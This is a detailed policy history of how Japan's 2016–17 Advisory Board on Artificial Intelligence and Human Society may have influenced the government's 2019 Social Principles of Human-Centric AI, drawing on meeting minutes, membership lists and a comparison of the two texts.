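# Japan's Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society and its influence on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

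## The two bodies and how one followed the other

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are seven non-binding principles that the Japanese government adopted in March 2019 for a society that makes wide use of artificial intelligence. Two years earlier, the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society had published a report on the ethical, legal, economic, educational, social and research questions that AI raises. The Advisory Board and the group that wrote the principles both worked from the Cabinet Office, which draws up strategy for the government as a whole. The report may have served as a first draft of the principles, but the order of events does not prove it. Other Japanese bodies were writing AI guidelines in the same years, and the Advisory Board held its last meeting fifteen months before the Cabinet Office began writing the principles.

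The names are easy to confuse, so here are the four main bodies.

| Body | Place in government | Active | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board | Cabinet Office, under the science and technology minister | May 2016 to January 2017 | Sort out the issues |
| MIC conference (Conference toward AI Network Society) | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) | From October 2016 | Write guidelines for developers and users of AI |
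| Review Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Under the AI Technology Strategy Council | May to December 2018 | Draft principles |
| Council for Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Under an expert meeting on AI strategy | From February 2019 | Finish the principles and propose them for adoption |

### Society 5.0 and the reason for a board

Japan plans its science policy five years at a time. The Cabinet adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan on 22 January 2016, and it took effect on 1 April (Harayama and Takegami, 2016, *The 5th Japan's Science and Technology Basic Plan Summary*). Much of the plan is about growth and competitiveness. Its leading idea was Society 5.0, a future society to follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page repeats the plan's definition of it as a "human-centered society"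 in which integrating cyberspace with physical space lets economic development and the solving of social problems go together. The planners had in mind connected systems for transport, energy, manufacturing and care, all drawing on shared data, with AI among the underlying technologies.

The Cabinet Office's *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2015), published a month before the Cabinet's decision, already names two ethical and legal problems on which the humanities and the sciences should work together: the protection of personal information, and the responsibility of manufacturers and service providers. Both reappear in the Advisory Board's work, so the Board was not the first in government to raise them.

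The Cabinet Office's *懇談会設置の背景* (slides on the background to the Board) quotes a longer passage from the plan's sixth chapter. The passage lists AI with genetic diagnosis and regenerative medicine as fields where society increasingly has to decide ethical and legal questions. Government was to open formal and informal channels between the people concerned and promote research across disciplines. It was then to use the results to forecast benefits, costs and unintended uses before deciding what rules or institutions to build. Where necessary, government and academic societies were also to write ethics guidelines.

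Officials call this kind of study ELSI, for the ethical, legal and social implications of a technology. The term comes from a programme attached to the Human Genome Project in the United States from 1990. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, a history of the government's AI principles, dates its first appearance in a Japanese policy document to 2004. Wright criticises ELSI in Japan for treating ethics as something to add after the engineering, a set of problems to clear away so that society can enjoy the technology. The Board's papers give this criticism some support. Its terms of reference refer to the sound progress of AI research and use, and the secretariat told the last meeting that the draft report was meant to steer AI development, not slow it.

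The immediate order came in the yearly innovation strategy that the Cabinet adopted on 24 May 2016. The Cabinet directed the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, to work out what AI research required from an ethical, legal and social standpoint. The Advisory Board first met six days later.

### Cases, angles and common issues

The minister of state for science and technology policy convened the Board, and Yuko Harayama, an executive member of the prime minister's council, chaired it. The other eleven members came from AI research and business, mathematics, philosophy and education, law, economics and the social study of science. Eight government offices, including MIC and the economy ministry, sent observers. The Board was a *kondankai*, roughly a discussion meeting. Fumio Shimpo, one of its lawyers, said at the end that this modest status, below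 that of a formal council or strategy meeting, had made such an open examination possible.

The Advisory Board met six times: on 30 May, 5 July, 28 July, 6 September and 18 October 2016, and on 20 January 2017. Between meetings, the Cabinet Office ran a public online questionnaire that drew 110 responses, and the members held a workshop with outside experts and students. From late November, the national science museum Miraikan ran small workshops for its visitors two or three times a week.

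The Board kept to technology that already existed or soon would. Harayama (2016) wrote "Not science fiction!" in *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, her slides for a meeting with British researchers. The members first chose four fields: mobility, manufacturing, personal services, and dialogue and communication. According to the minutes of the last meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回）議事録* (2017), they picked fields close to daily life in which Japanese industry was strong.

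Next they described near-future cases in each field. The working table that the Cabinet Office passed to the MIC conference in November 2016, as part of *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会* (2016), lists nine. Mobility includes cars with self-driving functions, ride-sharing and automated delivery. Manufacturing includes factory robots and machine-made creative works. Personal services include medical diagnosis, credit screening and recommendation systems. The last field has one case, which combines conversational agents and machine translation.

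The members then looked at every case from six angles. Three were the ethical, legal and social angles of ELSI. They added economics because of the likely effect on industry and jobs, education because children would live with the results, and research and development to give engineers something they could use. The result was a grid with the fields and their cases across the top and the angles down the side. The secretariat boxed similar questions in the same colour and read along each row to find the issue those questions shared.

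In the legal row, for example, the question for self-driving cars was who is responsible for an accident at each level of automation. For factories, it was whether a worker should be responsible when a power-assist suit misreads the electrical signals from the worker's muscles. The question of responsibility also came up for wrong diagnoses and for losses caused by translation errors. The row's common issue was therefore how to allocate responsibility. This included making responsibility clear for each stage of the technology, using insurance for risks that remain a matter of chance, and considering the risk of not using AI as well as the risk of using it.

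The secretariat thought the grid kept the discussion realistic, but warned that no set of cases could be complete. Shinya Ouchi, a labour lawyer, objected at the last meeting that employment appeared under both economics and education, and that he could not tell what the "social" heading was for. Harayama agreed that the headings overlapped. They were there to help the reader, and members had put each issue under the one where it mainly belonged. A heading that recurs in a later document is therefore weak evidence of borrowing, and a specific issue that recurs is better evidence.

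### What the 2017 report was for

The Board published its findings in the Cabinet Office report *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書*, dated 24 March 2017. The report was meant to set out the issues as different groups would see them, and the secretariat said explicitly that it was not meant to supply the answers. Some members wanted more, and the economist Masazumi Wakatabe asked for a few agreed policy recommendations, at least on employment. Harayama replied that it was hard at that stage to make concrete proposals to particular ministries, and that several members had already joined the work of MIC and other ministries. Shimpo wanted the report presented plainly as the start of a discussion, so that nobody would think it was all the Board could manage.

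The minister, Yosuke Tsuruho, told the board's last meeting that he would reflect its results in the government's innovation strategy for 2017, use them to start detailed work in the ministries, and publicise them abroad. A Cabinet Office official later described the closing chapter as saying that the report should assist the OECD's study of AI and that ministries should use it in making policy. The chapter also addresses researchers, companies, teachers and ordinary users. None of this commissioned a set of national principles. The closest the draft comes is a remark that someone should go on to consider which values the world ought to share.

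### From a list of issues to a set of principles

The Review Council had a different parent body from the Board. In April 2016, a month before the Board's first meeting, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe set up the AI Technology Strategy Council to direct AI policy across the ministries. Two years later, the Cabinet Office and five ministries jointly convened the Review Council under it. The strategy council's chair, Yuichiro Anzai, appointed Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo to lead the Review Council. Sudoh chose Hiroaki Kitano, who was then running a task force on AI principles for the business federation Keidanren, as vice-chair.

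The Review Council first met on 8 May 2018, more than thirteen months after the date of the 2017 report. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018) records that the Council's task was to write principles that Japan could bring to the G7 and the OECD. The Council could not simply have copied the Board's report, even if it admired it, because the report was a list of issues. Such a list can just note a conflict, such as the one between convenience and privacy, but the Council's principles had to state what people should do about it.

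During those thirteen months, MIC's experts also published draft guidelines for AI developers, in July 2017, and the G7's technology and industry ministers endorsed a vision of "human-centric AI" that September. The secretariat traced the Review Council's name to the G7 vision. So although the Fifth Basic Plan had called Society 5.0 human-centred in 2016, the phrase in the title of the principles is not evidence of the Board's influence.

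Staffing may have weakened the link further. Ichikawa (2025), writing about the repeated revisions of Japan's AI strategy, notes that the Cabinet Office depends on staff lent for short periods by other ministries, mostly MIC and the economy ministry. Such an office retains little knowledge of its earlier work and is open to the lending ministries' ideas. The attendance lists only partly fit this account. The two officials who presented the Board's draft in January 2017 were absent from the Review Council's first meeting, but two of their superiors attended both meetings.

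The Review Council met eight times, the last in December 2018. The Council then took over under a decision of 15 February 2019, which is appended to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Its task was to build on the Review Council's discussions and propose principles to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, the cross-government body for innovation policy. Sudoh and Kitano kept their posts. The Council met on 28 February, and the cross-government body adopted the Social Principles in March. The Council met less than two weeks after the decision, so it had little time for new drafting, and most of the substance must date from 2018. Wright treats the two bodies as one, set up by the Cabinet Office in 2018, which is a fair simplification for most purposes but omits the handover.

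### The parallel body at MIC

Meanwhile, MIC was running its own inquiry. It had convened a first group of experts in February 2016, before the Advisory Board existed, and that spring its minister presented eight draft principles for AI development at a G7 meeting in Japan. The Conference toward AI Network Society followed in October 2016, also chaired by Sudoh. It produced draft guidelines for developers in 2017, with nine principles, and draft principles for users in 2018. Both were soft law, meaning guidelines that firms are expected but not obliged to follow. One of Wright's interviewees attributed the odd phrase "AI network society" to a struggle between three ministries over responsibility for AI. On this account, MIC stressed the network because it is responsible for networks. The conference outlasted the Board by years, and its *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021) shows that it was still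 at work in August 2021. The two bodies also shared their work. MIC described its first group's work at the Board's opening meeting, and in November 2016 the Cabinet Office presented the Board's unfinished analysis to the MIC conference.

### What could count as evidence of influence

The movement of people and ideas between the bodies is the main difficulty in judging what the Board contributed. Minutes and membership lists can show, for example, that an official presented the 2017 report to the Review Council or that a person served on both bodies, but not what members had read or what the secretariat wrote between meetings. A member who had also worked on MIC's guidelines could have brought ideas from either the Board or MIC.

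Comparing the texts is a more direct test of influence, but two documents may resemble each other because both drew on a third. In its draft, the Board told researchers to follow the guidelines that MIC was then preparing, and discussed accountability, security, privacy and transparency. If those terms reappear in the 2019 Principles, they could have come from the Board, directly from MIC, or from the many foreign documents that also used them. A match is stronger evidence of the Board's influence when the point appears in the Board's work but not in these other sources.

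The OECD and G20 documents can show which ideas spread abroad, and their dates can rule out some of the routes. They are weaker evidence of what passed between the two Japanese bodies, because the Board had its own contact with the OECD. Harayama spoke at an OECD forum on AI in November 2016, eighteen months before the Review Council first met, so an idea of the Board's could have reached the OECD without passing through the Social Principles.

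## What the meeting records and membership lists show

### The first meeting

The Review Council heard about the 2017 report on its first day. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 8 May 2018, Takao Nitta, who ran the secretariat, summarised it before any other Japanese document. Four others followed: MIC's draft guidelines for developers, the economy ministry's guide to contracts over data and AI, the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), and the AI principles that Keidanren was still writing. The order probably means little, since the Cabinet Office hosted the meeting and would naturally start with its own report.

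In his brief summary, Nitta included the ethical part's concern that AI could rank people or steer their feelings, beliefs and behaviour without their knowledge. From the legal part, he listed responsibility for accidents, the balance between convenience and privacy, and rights in works that AI creates. He also mentioned training for changed jobs, a divide between people who can and cannot use AI, and the need to keep systems under control.

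Earlier in the meeting, however, Nitta had gone through the operating rules, which required the Review Council to draw fully on three domestic sources: MIC's draft guidelines, JSAI's guidelines and Keidanren's work. The list omits the 2017 report and the economy ministry's guide, probably because each of the three named sources was, or was about to become, a set of rules of conduct. Still, the rules did not exclude the report, because Nitta added that the secretariat wanted to bring all the domestic efforts together and reflect them in the discussion.

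Every member then spoke. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who works on AI and robots, warned that existing technology could not meet individual provisions in JSAI's guidelines and MIC's draft. The minutes show nobody taking up a point from the 2017 report by name. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, came closest when he complained that the ministries' reports were already slightly out of date, because their advice was to develop abilities that only humans have, and what only humans can do keeps changing.

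Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, was impatient with lists of problems of the kind the Advisory Board had spent eight months sorting out. He said Keidanren's task force saw no point in skimming over privacy and the other usual ethical items. At the end of the meeting he accepted that members had to keep known issues such as safety and privacy in mind, but he did not want them to spend their time going over these again. He wanted concrete policies and something Japan could tell the world. Kitano compared the position to being 5–0 down in an away match, and he and Yutaka Matsuo, who presented JSAI's guidelines, both argued that principles would be worth nothing if Japanese companies lost the market.

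The secretariat, not the members, chose the words "human-centric AI", taking them from the G7 vision of September 2017. MIC's official told the same meeting that the ministry's draft guidelines, published two months before the G7 vision, aimed at a "human-centred society", and MIC had been bringing its ideas to the G7 since 2016. MIC may therefore have influenced the G7's wording, though the minutes do not establish this.

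Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, wanted to drop the phrase "human-centric". He argued that "artificial" already means made by humans, so AI has humans at its centre by definition and the title made no sense. Osamu Sudoh, the chair, replied that Europeans and Americans often say "human-centric" and that it sounded odd only in Japanese. Hiroshi Nakagawa, an AI researcher at the RIKEN institute, agreed that the phrase would work abroad because people there tend to think of AI as a tool. The phrase survived mainly because foreign readers would recognise it. Hori objected instead to "AI society", which sounded to him like a society made up of AIs. Sudoh offered at most a subtitle, since the ministries had already set up the body under its existing name.

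### Where the drafts came from

The Cabinet Office's minutes show that members debated an outline at length at the sixth meeting, on 2 October, and went through fuller drafts at the seventh and eighth. Nobody appears to have mentioned the 2017 report in any of these debates. The omission is informative because the minutes run to about fifty pages a meeting and often show who supplied a passage.

The October outline listed five basic values: diversity, productivity, creativity, sustainability and safety. Kitano thought they came from an interim report by Keidanren, and said Keidanren had since decided that diversity and sustainability mattered most. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, asked for human dignity to be added, pointing out that it comes first in the preamble to the United Nations Charter. The November draft had three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

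In May, Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks sent a written opinion asking the Review Council to define AI. Nitta told the October meeting that, following Maruyama's comments, the outline would treat AI broadly, as advanced information systems.

The secretariat also invited a labour ministry official to present a report on employment by the ministry's advisory council. The Board had covered employment too, but this report was newer. The council expected demand to fall for workers whose tasks AI can take over and to rise for those whose skills complement it. It called for retraining and warned that hiring algorithms could discriminate unfairly.

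By December different members were writing different parts. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the eighth meeting, on 13 December, show members debating a clause about human rights without needing the 2017 report. The secretariat had listed freedom, equality and a few other values. Hori feared that readers would think anything missing from the list was unprotected, so he replaced it with the basic rights that "the constitution" guarantees. Sudoh added that this meant Japan's constitution. Kitano worried that this would tie the clause to a document that is almost impossible to amend, even if ideas of human rights widened. Takehiro Ohya, a philosopher of law, suggested "the constitution and international norms", which readers in other countries could apply to their own constitutions. Fukuoka preferred to leave constitutions out, because a totalitarian state could have one that protects very little.

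The report could have influenced a draft through the secretariat without this appearing in the minutes. Nitta, who summarised the report in May and presented the outlines in October and November, knew its contents and could have worked its points in without telling anyone. Members may also have discussed it over the summer, when the secretariat planned to hear from outside speakers. But the minutes do make it unlikely that members used the report as a working document while drafting.

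### Who sat on both bodies

The Cabinet Office's attendance lists for the first, sixth, seventh and eighth meetings name 25 members, including the chair, the vice-chair and those who sent a stand-in. Two of them, Arisa Ema and Matsuo, had been among the Board's twelve members. The MIC conference and Keidanren had at least as many people among the 25, and in stronger positions.

| Other body | People also on the Review Council | Position on the Review Council |
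|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board | Ema, Matsuo | Members |
| MIC conference | Sudoh, Susumu Hirano, Ohya and others | Sudoh was chair |
| Keidanren's work on AI principles | Kitano, Ataka, Shinichi Urakawa | Kitano was vice-chair |
| JSAI's ethics committee | Matsuo | Member; chair of the committee |

Sudoh and Kitano's positions mattered because they worked with the secretariat to plan each meeting and choose the writers, and they reserved the final edit for themselves. Neither had been a member of the Board.

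Matsuo did little to bring the Board's work into the Review Council. He attended as head of an association for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, and as chair of JSAI's ethics committee. In May he talked about industrial competition and the need to understand the technology, and said the Council should define AI carefully because any company could slip through a loose definition. He did not mention the Board. He is not on the attendance lists for November and December, when members reviewed the fuller drafts.

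Ema is a more promising link. She missed the first meeting, but at the sixth she made some of the most searching criticisms of the outline. She could not see how its sections fitted together, or how a chapter on changing industry led to any principle about jobs. Her main complaint, which she said she had raised before, was that the outline left out dialogue altogether. She argued that a society with many values will have conflicts and trade-offs, so people must be able to talk to one another about AI as well as accept it and make their own judgements. Sudoh agreed that dialogue was important. The December draft called for open discussion of how AI is used, adopted and run, and for ways to hear people who find it hard to speak up.

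This resembles the Board's work, which included holding workshops and asking the public for its views, but Ema cited "responsible research and innovation" rather than the Board. That European approach brings the public and other interested groups into decisions about research, and she could have brought the idea from her own field even if the Board had never met. It is therefore easier to credit Ema, a former Board member, with helping to get dialogue into the draft than to credit the Board itself.

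Ema also wrote the governance section of the December draft with Hori. She was absent that day, but Hori explained that Ema had cut his text heavily and replaced a phrase about acting nimbly across ministries with one easier for ordinary readers. Maruyama had noticed that his earlier point, that governance should adapt quickly because the technology moves fast, had disappeared. Sudoh promised to restore it. Ema therefore helped shape the text, but others overruled some of her changes.

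Continuity among officials faded. Yoshio Yamawaki and Hideo Shindo, the two senior Cabinet Office officials who had attended meetings of both bodies, are not on the lists for October, November or December, which fits Ichikawa's point about short postings. A third official from the Board's time, 市川 類, attended the December meeting as a member's stand-in, from a national research institute. In the only remark recorded under that name in the minutes, the speaker asked for clearer wording about disruptive innovation. MIC, by contrast, sent two officials to each of these four meetings.

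### MIC's guidelines and the argument over regulation

In a history based on documents and three interviews, Wright argues that the Social Principles essentially consolidated MIC's guidelines. The shared membership and the operating rules support this, but the Cabinet Office's minutes of the seventh meeting, on 6 November, complicate it.

Kitano had proposed in October that the Review Council separate principles for governments and society from principles for developers. He said most existing documents were aimed at developers. In November Hirano, a law professor, pointed out that the MIC conference had spent a year or two on principles for developers under Sudoh. The Review Council did not have time to go as deep, so he suggested that it refer to that work and concentrate on the principles for society, which were new. Sudoh and Kitano had already reached the same view with the secretariat.

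The drafters therefore left MIC's main subject largely to MIC but kept its ideas. Kitano said in December that the principles for society by then contained nearly all the concepts in the principles for developers. The December draft's headings include privacy, security, transparency and accountability, which are all among MIC's nine principles of 2017, as well as education, fair competition and innovation, which are not. "Consolidated" therefore describes about half the text well. Three interviews are also a narrow basis for comparing MIC's influence with Keidanren's, since the Review Council had 25 members and the support of six government offices.

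Wright also makes the charge of "ethics-washing", or publishing ethical principles as a substitute for binding rules. A critic could find a good deal in the minutes to support this. Ohya told the first meeting that other countries would ignore a proposal that openly favoured Japanese industry, so Japan had to use fine words for principles that helped it. He said the practical and idealistic sides had to be harmonised. Hori, by contrast, thought a body writing for an international audience should worry less about whether Japan won and more about what was good for humanity.

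In May, Ataka wanted a ban in principle on using AI for weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. In November, Noriko Kondo, who runs a volunteer group on technology for older people, asked for a message about peace. Ataka now objected that such a text would only tie Japan's own hands, and Sudoh agreed that this was a danger. Kitano thought disarmament talks were a better place for the subject. Sudoh left the matter pending, saying it was risky to take something to the G20 that governments could not agree on.

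On 27 November the newspaper *Nikkei* reported on its front page that the principles would centre on making companies accountable, and mentioned legislation. Sudoh opened the December meeting by denying both. He said that the government, the secretariat and the chairs had no such plan, and that the approach was non-binding and based on good practice. He preferred another newspaper's headline, which put the use of AI ahead of regulation. When Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether anyone could be punished for breaking the principles, Sudoh answered that they were ideals and that he hoped guidelines would reflect them.

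But the members also had reasons for favoring soft law besides pleasing business. A large company had once told Hirano that its household robots were ready, but that it was afraid to sell them because one accident would ruin its name. He wanted preventive measures, looser than regulation, that would help the public accept the technology. Yutaka Kidawara, who led research on machine translation and dialogue systems, said companies held back because they did not know which data they could use or what a talking machine might say. A guideline could help them. Maruyama's argument for adaptable governance also supports soft law, since a guideline is easier to revise than a statute.

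Ohya's own argument was more unusual because it partly favored law. He counted everything from criminal penalties to self-regulation as regulation, and thought people in the industry were too wary of the legal kind. He said that in a democracy, an unexpected accident in an unregulated field can lead to very strict rules overnight, which then take enormous effort to loosen, and gave Japan's aviation rules for drones as an example. He therefore thought it sensible to have some law in place beforehand, at a level that would not discourage development. Yusuke Suzuki, Fukuoka's stand-in at that meeting, agreed that early precautions could protect companies from a public backlash. In October Fukuoka added that developers needed to know in advance who would be responsible for an accident, so that nobody would build a self-driving car and then be imprisoned over an accident.

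Both motives shaped the editing in December. Fukuoka, who had seen the *Nikkei* article make principles look like duties, objected to a clause about systems that use personal data. It called for these systems to ensure that the data was accurate and to give the person concerned a real part in how they worked. He thought this went further than the European Union's data protection law. Ohya, who had helped write the clause, said he had meant something much weaker than the European rules and had chosen the word "involvement" because it demands less than control or consent. Kitano warned that nobody would read the footnotes that explained this.

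The fairness clause asked for data to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa, an insurance executive, said that ordinary companies could then hardly build anything, because real data always has gaps. Kidawara imagined users asking why a speech recogniser understood another dialect but not theirs. Ohya and Nakagawa wanted to require makers to explain how they ensure that a system works properly, instead of how it works, because nobody could yet explain the inner workings in a way people would understand. A company would welcome these changes, but they also avoid promising something that engineers could not deliver. The charge of ethics-washing is strongest against the decision to rule out legislation and weaker against edits like these.

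The members agreed on the three basic values and the headings of the seven principles before the public was consulted. In December, with these agreed, Sudoh planned to settle the wording with Kitano and the secretariat, email it to members and then open a public consultation, so that the government could adopt the principles in March 2019.

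## What the 2017 report and the 2019 principles have in common

Ideas from the 2017 report may have entered the Social Principles even if nobody cited the report during drafting. Both documents are short enough to compare point by point.

### The Board's twenty issues

The Board set out twenty issues under its six angles in the Cabinet Office's Japanese-language report. An English table, also from the Cabinet Office, adds the questions behind the issues.

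Four of the issues are ethical. The Board asked how to divide decisions between people and machines, and worried that AI could steer or rank people without their knowledge. It also expected that machines that extend the senses would change ideas of what a human being is. The last ethical issue was how to value things that AI makes or helps to make. For example, people might doubt their first impression of a work after learning that AI had made it.

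The first legal issue is responsibility for accidents. The Board also wanted to protect people's privacy while keeping big data useful, and raised the right to see one's own data and move it elsewhere. It noted that the algorithm's developer, the suppliers of training data, the service provider and the final creator might all have a claim to a work made with AI. It also asked whether basic legal concepts, especially human responsibility, still work when a person and a learning system produce a result together.

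On economic issues, the Board considered workers, companies and the government separately. It said workers would need more creative skills and companies would have to retrain and reassign staff. It said the government should help people change jobs, maintain a safety net and spread the gains fairly. In discussing automated factories, it also asked whether to consider a basic income.

The 2017 report raises only two educational issues. People should learn to use AI within its limits, and they should strengthen abilities that AI then seemed to lack, such as deep understanding of meaning or imagination in unfamiliar situations. The Board thought children's education was especially urgent because education takes so long.

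The social issues are the most concrete. The Board held that society cannot force people to use AI, and asked whether elderly people should have to switch to self-driving cars for safety and efficiency. It also warned of an "AI divide". Cheap ride-sharing helps poorer people only if they can use a smartphone. If enough passengers switch, ordinary taxis may become expensive or scarce, leaving people who cannot use ride-sharing worse off than before. The third issue is dependence and new kinds of conflict, including addiction to conversational agents.

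For research and development, the Board listed professional ethics and accountability, then security, privacy, control and transparency. It also wanted clear information for the public, research that includes the humanities, and a diversity of AI technologies.

### What the government adopted

The Cabinet Office's English text of the Social Principles starts with three values. Dignity means using AI as a tool that extends people's abilities, without letting it control them. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers social inequality as well as the environment.

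The Social Principles then describe an AI-Ready Society, one that has made the changes it needs to get the most out of AI. Everyone would know enough about AI to use it at work and in daily life, companies would base their plans on using it, and all information would exist in a form that AI can analyse. The Social Principles call for changes in people's abilities, social systems, industry, innovation and governance.

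Then come the seven principles, which the drafters addressed mainly to legislators and government bodies:

1. **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe the rights in the constitution and international standards, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
2. **Education and literacy:** everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age.
3. **Privacy:** AI must not use personal data in ways that harm freedom, dignity or equality.
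4. **Security:** society weighs the risks against the benefits and does not rely on only a few types of AI.
5. **Fair competition:** no country or company uses a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI treats people without unjustified discrimination, and they get explanations that suit the case.
7. **Innovation:** universities and companies work together across borders, and the government removes rules that get in the way.

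Two points discussed in December are reflected in the final text. The first principle includes Takehiro Ohya's idea of pairing the constitution with international norms. The text also keeps the substance of the privacy clause that Shinnosuke Fukuoka thought too strong, including its provisions for accuracy and for people to be "substantially involved" in managing the privacy of their data.

Social Principles of Human-Centric AI has a separate level for developers and operators, which takes up only two paragraphs and lists no principles. The document asks them to write and follow their own, in line with the social principles, and calls for a quick international consensus within a non-binding framework.

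### Shared, new and missing themes

The table's last column covers MIC's eight basic ideas (2016), nine development principles (2017) and ten draft principles for users (2018). All three sets appear in the MIC conference's draft report for 2018.

| Group | Theme | 2017 report | Social Principles | MIC's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both | Hidden manipulation | Ethical issue | Dignity; principle 1 | Under dignity and autonomy |
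| In both | Over-dependence | Social issue | Dignity; principle 1 | Under dignity and autonomy |
| In both | Education | Two issues | Principle 2 | Discussed, but not a principle |
| In both | AI divide | Social issue | Principles 1 and 2 | Benefits for everyone, 2016 |
| In both | Discrimination | Social issue | Principle 6 | Fairness, 2018 |
| In both | Privacy | Legal and research issue | Principle 3 | Principle, 2017 and 2018 |
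| In both | Accountability | Research issue | Principle 6 | Principle, 2017 and 2018 |
| New or much stronger in 2019 | Fair competition | Warning about monopoly | Principle 5 | Basic idea, 2016 |
| New or much stronger in 2019 | Innovation | Part of industrial policy | Principle 7 | Basic idea, 2016 |
| New or much stronger in 2019 | AI-Ready Society | Absent | Central vision | Only as Keidanren's plan |
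| Faint or absent in 2019 | Accidents and insurance | First legal issue | One general line on responsibility | Left for later work |
| Faint or absent in 2019 | Rights in AI-made works | Legal issue | Absent | Left for later work |
| Faint or absent in 2019 | Freedom not to use AI | First social issue | Absent | Not a principle |

The 2019 principle of fair competition had some precedent in the Board's work. The Board had noted that a few companies gained great power by exploiting big data, and it wanted to avoid a repeat with AI. The Cabinet Office's excerpts from the Board's discussions include a suggestion to look at competition law in case a few platforms came to control every industry. MIC's group was closer to the 2019 headings, because one of its basic ideas from 2016 combined innovative research with fair competition.

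The fifth principle also warns against a country using its dominance in AI to infringe the sovereignty of others. Kazuto Ataka made a similar point at the Review Council's first meeting. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he wanted to stop companies from particular countries taking all the profit and to give a proper share to the places where they offer their services.

The AI-Ready Society has the clearest origin of any theme in the table. Keidanren's task force first met in January 2018, and by the middle of the year MIC's experts reported that it planned to call for AI-ready organisations and an AI-ready society. In May, Hiroaki Kitano told the Review Council that AI would achieve little unless organisations and society were restructured first, and spoke of an "AI-Ready Japan". Ataka went further and wanted Japan to propose an AI-ready planet. So the vice-chair and another member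 of the task force both promoted the idea on the first day. The Board had already discussed many of the elements, such as retraining, new ways of running companies and changes to the law, but it had not combined them into a programme for adapting society to AI.

This programme is hard to reconcile with the Board's concern for people who would rather not use AI. Under the first principle, people must decide for themselves how to use AI when they use it. The principle does not protect the choice not to use AI, and everyone in the AI-Ready Society is expected to learn to use it. The 2017 report offers more support to someone such as an elderly driver who wants to keep an ordinary car.

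The other two omissions are easier to explain. The 2019 text mentions insurance only as one of the industries that must adapt, and it assigns responsibility to the "appropriate stakeholders", depending on the problem. It does not say who should pay when a self-driving car injures someone, and it does not mention copyright. The drafters had heard about both subjects in Takao Nitta's summary of the 2017 report, but specialists were already working on them. The land and transport ministry had a study group on liability for self-driving cars, which reported in March 2018 on cases such as a crash caused by a hacker, and a government committee on intellectual property had dealt with works made by AI a year earlier. The drafters may well have thought that neither subject belonged in a short list of principles.

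### Steering people without their knowledge

Hidden manipulation is a theme in both texts, and the Board described it in unusual detail. Its main example was a recommendation system that suggests purchases, careers or political issues and influences users who believe they are acting of their own free will. The Board also asked whether companies may profile and rank people without their knowledge, and how far people can accept AI that changes their emotions, affections and faith. In its discussions, members raised the possibility of using political profiles to manipulate votes, and one warned that whoever chooses the data for an AI system can steer behaviour through it. The Board concluded that ethical discussion might be especially necessary when people are unaware that this is happening.

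Under dignity, the Social Principles reject a society that uses AI to control human behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience. The first principle calls for education and other measures to prevent people from relying too heavily on AI or using it to "manipulate other people's decision-making".

The concern is much the same, but the references to awareness, emotions and beliefs are gone. The first principle is also about people who misuse AI, whereas the Board worried about what a system might do even if nobody meant any harm. Suppose a shopping service trains its recommendations only to increase sales, and they gradually change what its customers want. The Board's description covers this case, but the first principle does so only if the company is misusing AI. A critic could still appeal to the passage on dignity. The shift to misuse fits Ataka's argument in May that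 preventing misuse matters more than preventing AI from running out of control, but the minutes do not show whether he had any part in the wording.

MIC's 2018 draft is closer to the Social Principles than the Board's report is. Its experts asked whether users should have to watch for the risks that AI will manipulate their decisions or emotions and that they will depend on it too much. They put both risks under a principle of dignity and autonomy. The Social Principles also put manipulation next to over-dependence, connect both with dignity and refer to decision-making. The Board had treated manipulation as an ethical issue and dependence as a social one. Only the reference to behaviour in the Social Principles suggests the Board's influence here, and the word is too common to prove much.

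The 2017 report could still have influenced the 2019 principles indirectly. It came out more than a year before MIC's draft, and the Cabinet Office had shown MIC's experts the Board's unfinished analysis even earlier. The Board's concern could have passed to MIC and from there to the Review Council. If so, it was MIC's experts who turned it into something like the 2019 wording.

### How much points to the Board

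Every theme in the first part of the table also appears somewhere in MIC's texts, and several appear in almost everything written about AI ethics in those years. JSAI (人工知能学会) published its guidelines in February 2017, a month before the date of the Board's report. Yutaka Matsuo told the Review Council that they set out quite ordinary things, such as developing AI for the happiness of humanity. The guidelines also cover privacy, fairness, security and accountability. Matsuo also belonged to the Board, so the guidelines and the Board's report were not independent of each other.

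The European Union's expert group covered accountability, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency in its draft guidelines of December 2018. The Japanese drafters cite the group's work when discussing how to define AI. But they had settled their values and headings by mid-December, so the European draft could have affected little more than the wording. Since privacy and accountability appear in all these texts, their inclusion in the 2019 principles is almost no evidence of where the Review Council got them.

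Some of the Board's material had come from MIC. The excerpts from the Board's discussions list all eight of the draft principles that MIC's first group produced in 2016, including transparency, control, security and accountability. They also use that group's term "AI network system". Several people could also have carried MIC's ideas to the Review Council. Besides Osamu Sudoh, they include Kitano, who was a member of the MIC conference, and Arisa Ema, the more promising link with the Board, who also sat on the conference's subcommittees.

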